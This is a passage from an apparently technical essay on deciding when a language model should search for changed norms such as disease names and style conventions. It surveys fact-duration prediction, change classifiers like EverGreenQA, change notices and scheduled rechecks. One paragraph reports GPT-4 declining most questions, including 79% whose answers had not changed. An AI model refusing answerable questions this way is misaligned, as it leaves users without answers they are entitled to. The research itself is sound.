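For the thirty-year convention, the bracket falls to zero when *h* reaches about 3%. Beyond that, a search does more harm than good, however few resources it uses. In the previous section's invented example, a search returned only an outdated page 10% of the time and the model followed it 30% of the time, so *h* is also 3%. For the office, the limit is about 21%. So the less likely a norm is to have changed, the better the search results have to be.

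### Where norms break the assumptions

If norms are assumed to change at a constant rate, a norm's history has no effect on its chance of changing. Under that assumption, a name that campaigners have attacked for months is as likely to be replaced next week as one that nobody has questioned. "Monkeypox" had been in use since 1970, and a rate of one change in 52 years gives a 0.3% chance of a new name in the two months before WHO's announcement. Given that summer's dispute over the name, a sensible forecaster would have put the chance much higher.

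Guidelines also depart from the constant rate because they change in editions. The chance that the PCOS guideline drops the old name altogether is low until its 2028 edition appears and then jumps.

A norm's rate of change is also hard to estimate. Offices change hands often enough that one can estimate the rate by counting the changes. A name that has lasted fifty years might have a rate close to zero, but a name that changes six times a century on average would still have a 5% chance of lasting that long. Over 18 months, those rates give chances of change from almost zero to 9%. One could pool the name with similar names, but the estimate would then depend on whether "similar" means all disease names or only those that people have called stigmatizing.

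Norms also tend to change together. "Master", "slave" and "whitelist" all came under pressure in 2020, and a new edition of a style guide can revise dozens of rules at once. If the ten conventions in the table always changed together, the chance of finding at least one change would be 5% instead of 39%. Letters would still average about half an outdated convention each, but a few would have all ten and the rest would have none.

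If all ten conventions come from one style guide, a system can check them all with a single one-cent search for the guide's latest edition. Finding that one convention has changed is also a reason to check the others.

### Predicting how long a fact lasts

Zhang and Choi, who measured how accuracy fell between 2018 and 2021, also trained a small language model to predict how long a fact stays true. They turned each fact into a statement, added the word "lasting" and two blanks, and had the model fill the blanks with one of 13 durations. The training examples came from dated Wikidata records and from news sentences that mention a duration, such as a report of a goalkeeper's 12-month contract. For facts from real search queries, their models came within three years of the true duration 65% of the time, compared with 11% for always guessing the average.

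They then used the predicted durations to lower the confidence of a question-answering system:

$$\text{adjusted confidence} = \text{confidence} \times \sum_{d \ge m} P(d)$$

*P(d)* is the predicted probability that the fact lasts for a time *d*, and *m* is the time since training. The sum is an estimated survival probability, so this is the full product, of which uncertainty triggers compute only part. A learned forecast replaces the constant rate.

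For the model that answered from memory, the adjustment cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy on the 2021 answers from 0.26 to 0.13, almost as much as knowing exactly which answers had changed. Much of the improvement came from lowering confidence overall, since subtracting the same amount from every answer's confidence cut the gap to 0.18. But a search trigger depends on how well the scores rank right answers above wrong ones, and the adjustment did not improve that ranking, with an AUROC of 0.77 before and after.

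Zhang and Choi tested a system that answered from memory and searched a 2021 copy of Wikipedia if the fact was at least 50% likely to have changed.

| System | Questions searched | Exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 0% | 17.4% |
| Search if a change is at least 50% likely | 45.7% | 20.5% |
| Always search | 100% | 19.6% |

The trigger's lead over always searching is about three answers out of 322, so it could easily be luck. The reduction in searches is clearer, since the trigger did about as well with less than half as many.

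The 50% threshold suits questions like these, about half of whose answers had changed within three years, but it would not suit norms. A thirty-year convention takes 21 years to become 50% likely to have changed, and the model will be out of use by then. If a stale answer costs a dollar, the cost rule sets the threshold at 1.7%, which the convention reaches about six months after the cutoff. For slow-changing norms, the choice of threshold may therefore matter more than the quality of the forecast.

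The method has other weaknesses, most of which Zhang and Choi point out. It does not consider when a fact became true, so it treats a governor in the last month of a term as no more likely to be replaced soon than one who has just taken office. A fact can change earlier than expected, and typical durations can change too, as with the title of world's tallest building. All the data concern facts rather than norms.

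Zhang and Choi put the same questions to GPT-4 without an explicit estimate of how likely each answer was to have changed. It declined to answer 95% of the questions whose answers had changed and 79% of those whose answers had not. If each refusal had triggered a search, GPT-4 would have caught nearly every change, but it would have searched almost as often as a model that always searches.

### Which questions have answers that change?

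A simpler approach sorts questions by whether their answers change. *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?* (Pletenev, Marina and colleagues, 2025) introduces a dataset for this called EverGreenQA. It has 4,757 questions, most of them from people using an AI assistant, plus 1,449 that a language model generated. Linguists labeled each question "evergreen" or "mutable" and wrote an answer. The questions are in Russian, with machine translations into six other languages.

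The researchers trained a small classifier, EG-E5, on about three-quarters of the questions and tested it on the rest. Its average F1 score, which penalizes both false alarms and misses and has a maximum of 1, was 0.91. The best general-purpose model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, scored 0.88 when given ten examples, and GPT-4.1 scored 0.81. EG-E5 had the advantage of training on the same kind of questions as the test. Its average fell to 0.85 on translated questions from FreshQA, the set that Vu and colleagues used to test FreshPrompt, even though the researchers had used those questions to choose among versions of the classifier.

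EG-E5 wrongly classified stable answers as changeable about twice as often as it classified changeable answers as stable. The first kind of error causes only a needless search. But the published errors closest to norms are of the second, more harmful kind. The classifier predicted permanent answers for "Which tea is the healthiest?" and for a question about how parents may use a Russian state benefit to build a house.

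Pletenev and colleagues also looked at what predicts whether GPT-4o searches. They typed 400 questions into its web interface, half of them evergreen and half mutable, and recorded whether it searched. Searching had a correlation of at least 0.66 with changeability, whether judged by the linguists or by EG-E5, but only 0.20 to 0.36 with measures of uncertainty.

This suggests that likely change, in effect, triggered GPT-4o's searches. But the comparison with uncertainty is probably unfair, because the uncertainty scores appear to come from the eleven open models that the researchers had tested earlier. GPT-4o's own uncertainty might have predicted its searches better. In those eleven models, uncertainty was only weakly related to changeability (0.17 to 0.35), which agrees with what Fierro and colleagues found. All the questions were factual and asked openly for the thing that might have changed,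 so the experiment does not show what GPT-4o would do if asked for a clinic notice.

### A change test among other tests

Cheng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Unified Active Retrieval for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, combined a test for changeable answers with three others. Each is a small classifier that reads the model's hidden state at the end of the user's request, so it adds almost no computing time. The system applies them in a fixed order:

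1. If the user asks for a search, it searches.
2. If the request needs no factual knowledge, it does not search.
3. If the answer changes over time, it searches.
4. Otherwise, it searches only if the model does not seem to know the answer.

Cheng and colleagues trained the third test on changeable questions from a dataset about facts that vary by year and stable questions from TriviaQA. The test alone was 99.4% accurate on new questions from the same two sources. Within the full system, where the other tests also make mistakes, accuracy was 87% to 88%.

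The near-perfect score may partly reflect a difference in style between the two datasets. The system searched 73% to 79% of the time on FreshQA questions whose answers change, compared with more than 99% on the dataset that supplied its training questions. When Pletenev and colleagues tried the method on their own English questions, it scored 0.50, below a random baseline of 0.64. They attribute this to the assumption that all answers in a quiz dataset are stable. Their classifier labelled about 6% of the TriviaQA questions they examined as unstable, including one that asks for the current Attorney General for England and Wales.

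Even so, the change test seems to have helped. On the same FreshQA questions, FLARE, which relies on token probabilities, searched only 56% to 57% of the time. (Cheng and colleagues had removed its opening search.)

Step 2 may keep the system from checking whether a norm has changed. Cheng and colleagues list writing a rap about staying positive among the requests that need no factual knowledge. "Draft a clinic notice about monkeypox vaccination" is also a writing task, and if step 2 classes it with the rap, the system never reaches the test for change. Moving the test for change ahead of step 2 would fix this, but that test would still have been trained on questions about facts.

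In *KBM* (short for "knowledge boundary model"), Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) had a model answer each training question 30 times. In one version, they labeled a question "known" if at least 90% of the answers were right, and in another they based the label on how consistent the answers were. A second model learned to predict the label, and the system searches when that model predicts "unknown".

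On FreshQA, the accuracy-based version searched on 95% of questions with fast-changing answers, 92% with slow-changing answers and 76% with answers that never change. Zhang, Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the method captures changing answers, but the labels contain no information about change. The model answered only 30% of the changeable questions correctly from memory, against 40% of the stable ones, so a method that only detects ignorance would produce the same pattern. The consistency-based version is an uncertainty trigger with the sampling done in advance, so it would label a question "known" if the model consistently gave the same outdated answer.

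### Do the training data include norms?

None of these datasets sets out to cover norms, and their labels would often be wrong for them.

| Method | What the labels record | Questions that depend on norms |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-duration prediction | How long a fact lasted, from dated records or news sentences | Apparently none |
| EverGreenQA | Whether linguists expect the answer to change | A few that depend on official rules, such as the one about the state benefit, which they labeled mutable |
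| Unified Active Retrieval | Which dataset a question came from | Probably few in the test for change; a letter or notice could appear among requests labeled as needing no search |
| KBM | Whether the model answers accurately or consistently | Probably some among its medical exam questions, labeled only as known or unknown |

EverGreenQA's labeling guide counts a fact in most fields as established if it has not changed for 20 to 30 years. By that standard, an annotator in September 2022 would have labeled the name "monkeypox" evergreen. The standard works for the area of a country, but it also leads annotators to label old conventions evergreen, and those are the conventions a model is most likely to be confident about.

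A two-way label also leaves out time. The cost rule depends on how often a norm changes and how long ago the training cutoff was, so a convention can be safe to recall one month after the cutoff and worth checking two years later. A dataset for norms would therefore need to record who sets each norm and how often they revise it. It would also need ordinary writing tasks, labeled with the norms they depend on.

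### Change notices

All the methods above forecast change from past patterns. A trigger that uses text from after the cutoff can respond to the change itself, so the argument from two histories does not apply to it. A system could collect change notices, such as WHO's announcement about mpox, from health agencies, guideline committees and style guides, and record the old version, the new version, the date and the issuing body for each. It would then check incoming requests against these records.

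The clinic notice would be easy to match because the request contains the word "monkeypox". If the request only described the disease, the system could compare the list with the model's draft, where the old name would probably appear. The notice can also include requirements that a check of each sentence would miss, such as the need to give both "PCOS" and "PMOS".

Anthropic's handwritten correction about a closed helpline already works somewhat like this. A separate list could hold thousands of corrections, because only those that match a request would go into the prompt.

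Matching is harder when a norm has no distinctive wording. A revised recommendation on when to start a treatment could affect a request that uses none of the guideline's terms. The system would have to match by meaning, which requires some of the judgment that the list was supposed to replace. False matches are also possible. For example, a caption about the "monkeypox virus" would match the notice but should stay as it is.

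No published test of such a system for norms seems to exist. Search engines face a similar problem, however, because they store copies of web pages that go out of date. Some websites send signals when a page changes. Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Crawling Algorithm Utilizing Noisy Change-Indicating Signals*, worked out how far to trust these signals. Suppose a source announces a share *q* of its changes, and a share *w* of its notices are false alarms. If *n* notices have arrived in the *t* years since the last check, then

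$$P(\text{unchanged}) = e^{-(1-q)rt} \times w^{n}$$

The first factor covers changes that nobody announced. The second is the chance that every notice was a false alarm.

The researchers, all at Google, measured the signals from sitemaps, which are files that list a website's pages and can state when each was last updated. They used pages whose signals an earlier study had assumed to be perfect. Fewer than 20% of the signals matched a real change, and fewer than half of the changes had a matching signal. This is partly because people disagree about what counts as a change. A corrected typo, for example, counts for some purposes but not for others.

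The next table applies the formula to the thirty-year convention, 18 months after the cutoff. It assumes that the source announces half of its changes and that 80% of its notices are false alarms. These rates are roughly the best that are consistent with the sitemap measurements.

| Situation | Chance of a change | A search pays if a stale answer costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| The system receives no notices from anyone | 4.9% | 34 cents |
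| It follows the source, and no notice has arrived | 2.5% | 68 cents |
| One notice has arrived | 22% | 8 cents |

Even a poor signal changes the decision considerably. Notices from a guideline committee should contain far fewer false alarms, because the committee writes them to tell readers what is new. It is harder to say how many changes such committees leave unannounced.

### Scheduled rechecks

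A system can also look without waiting for a notice. It would keep a list of norms, each with its current version, and check every entry on a schedule. The formal model for this comes from Cho and Garcia-Molina, in *Synchronizing a database to Improve Freshness*, who studied how to keep a copy of the web up to date. They define freshness as the share of the copy that matches the original. If an item changes at rate *r* and the system checks it at regular intervals of *I* years, its average freshness is

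$$\bar{F} = \frac{1 - e^{-rI}}{rI}$$

An office that changes hands every five years on average would be up to date 91% of the time with yearly checks and 99% with monthly ones. For the thirty-year convention, the figures are 98% and 99.9%. (This assumes that every check finds the current version.)

When checks happen as often as changes on average, evenly spaced checks give a freshness of 63% and checks at random moments give 50%.

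Cho and Garcia-Molina warn that checking items more often the faster they change can leave a system less up to date overall than checking them all equally often. Suppose a website's posting rules change 12 times a year, a style rule changes once a year, and the system can make 13 checks a year. By their formula, average freshness is 63% if the system divides the checks in proportion, 12 and 1, and 69% if it divides them equally. Equal division does better because a check on the style rule stays good for months, while the posting rules soon change again.

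Most norms change so slowly that almost any regular schedule would keep the list fresh, so it makes more sense to prioritize the norms that matter most. *Optimal Crawling Strategies for Web Search Engines* proposes a similar approach for web pages, using an "embarrassment metric" that counts how often a user clicks on a search result and finds that the page no longer fits the query. For norms, one would also weight each entry by the harm a stale answer could do, the *L* in the cost rule.

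Rechecks are cheap because their cost depends on the number of norms, not the number of requests. At one cent per search, checking 10,000 norms every month costs $100 a month, while searching for each of ten million messages a day costs about $100,000 a day. A scheduled check can also use a direct question, such as "What name does WHO recommend for this disease?", and models with search tools rarely get the facts wrong on questions of that kind. An indirect request then only has to be matched to the right entry in the list.

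Cho and Garcia-Molina checked their model against data from 270 websites over more than four months. That was long enough to test the assumed pattern of change because web pages change often. Disease names change so rarely that even four years would be too short for the same test.

### When nobody announces the change

US health agencies went back to "monkeypox" without an official announcement. A system that relied on notices would have kept writing "mpox" for a clinic that follows the CDC. A monthly check of the CDC's pages would have found the reversal. Rechecks can therefore catch unannounced changes if the body publishes its current usage and the system has that page on its list.

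Many norms have no such page. No organization decides how to address an elder in a letter, or whether a wedding guest may bring a companion when the invitation names only the guest. A scheduled search can collect recent advice on these questions, but a shift in the advice may reflect a change in the norm, in who writes advice columns, or in the search engine's ranking. A list also cannot include a norm that its makers never thought of, such as one that arises around a new technology.

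A change notice can appear long before practice has fully changed. Several years after the initiative recommended replacing the old terms, programmers had cut their use of them by only about half. Change notices track what organizations recommend, which is often the right standard for a clinic or a newspaper, but someone writing to a colleague may need to know what people actually do.

For norms that nobody announces, *q* is zero, and Busa-Fekete and colleagues' formula reduces to the survival probability *e*⁻ʳᵗ. The system must again guess from a rate of change, which is hardest to estimate for these norms. Surveys twenty years apart, like those that Eriksson and colleagues compared, are very little help to a system deciding whether to search 18 months after its cutoff.
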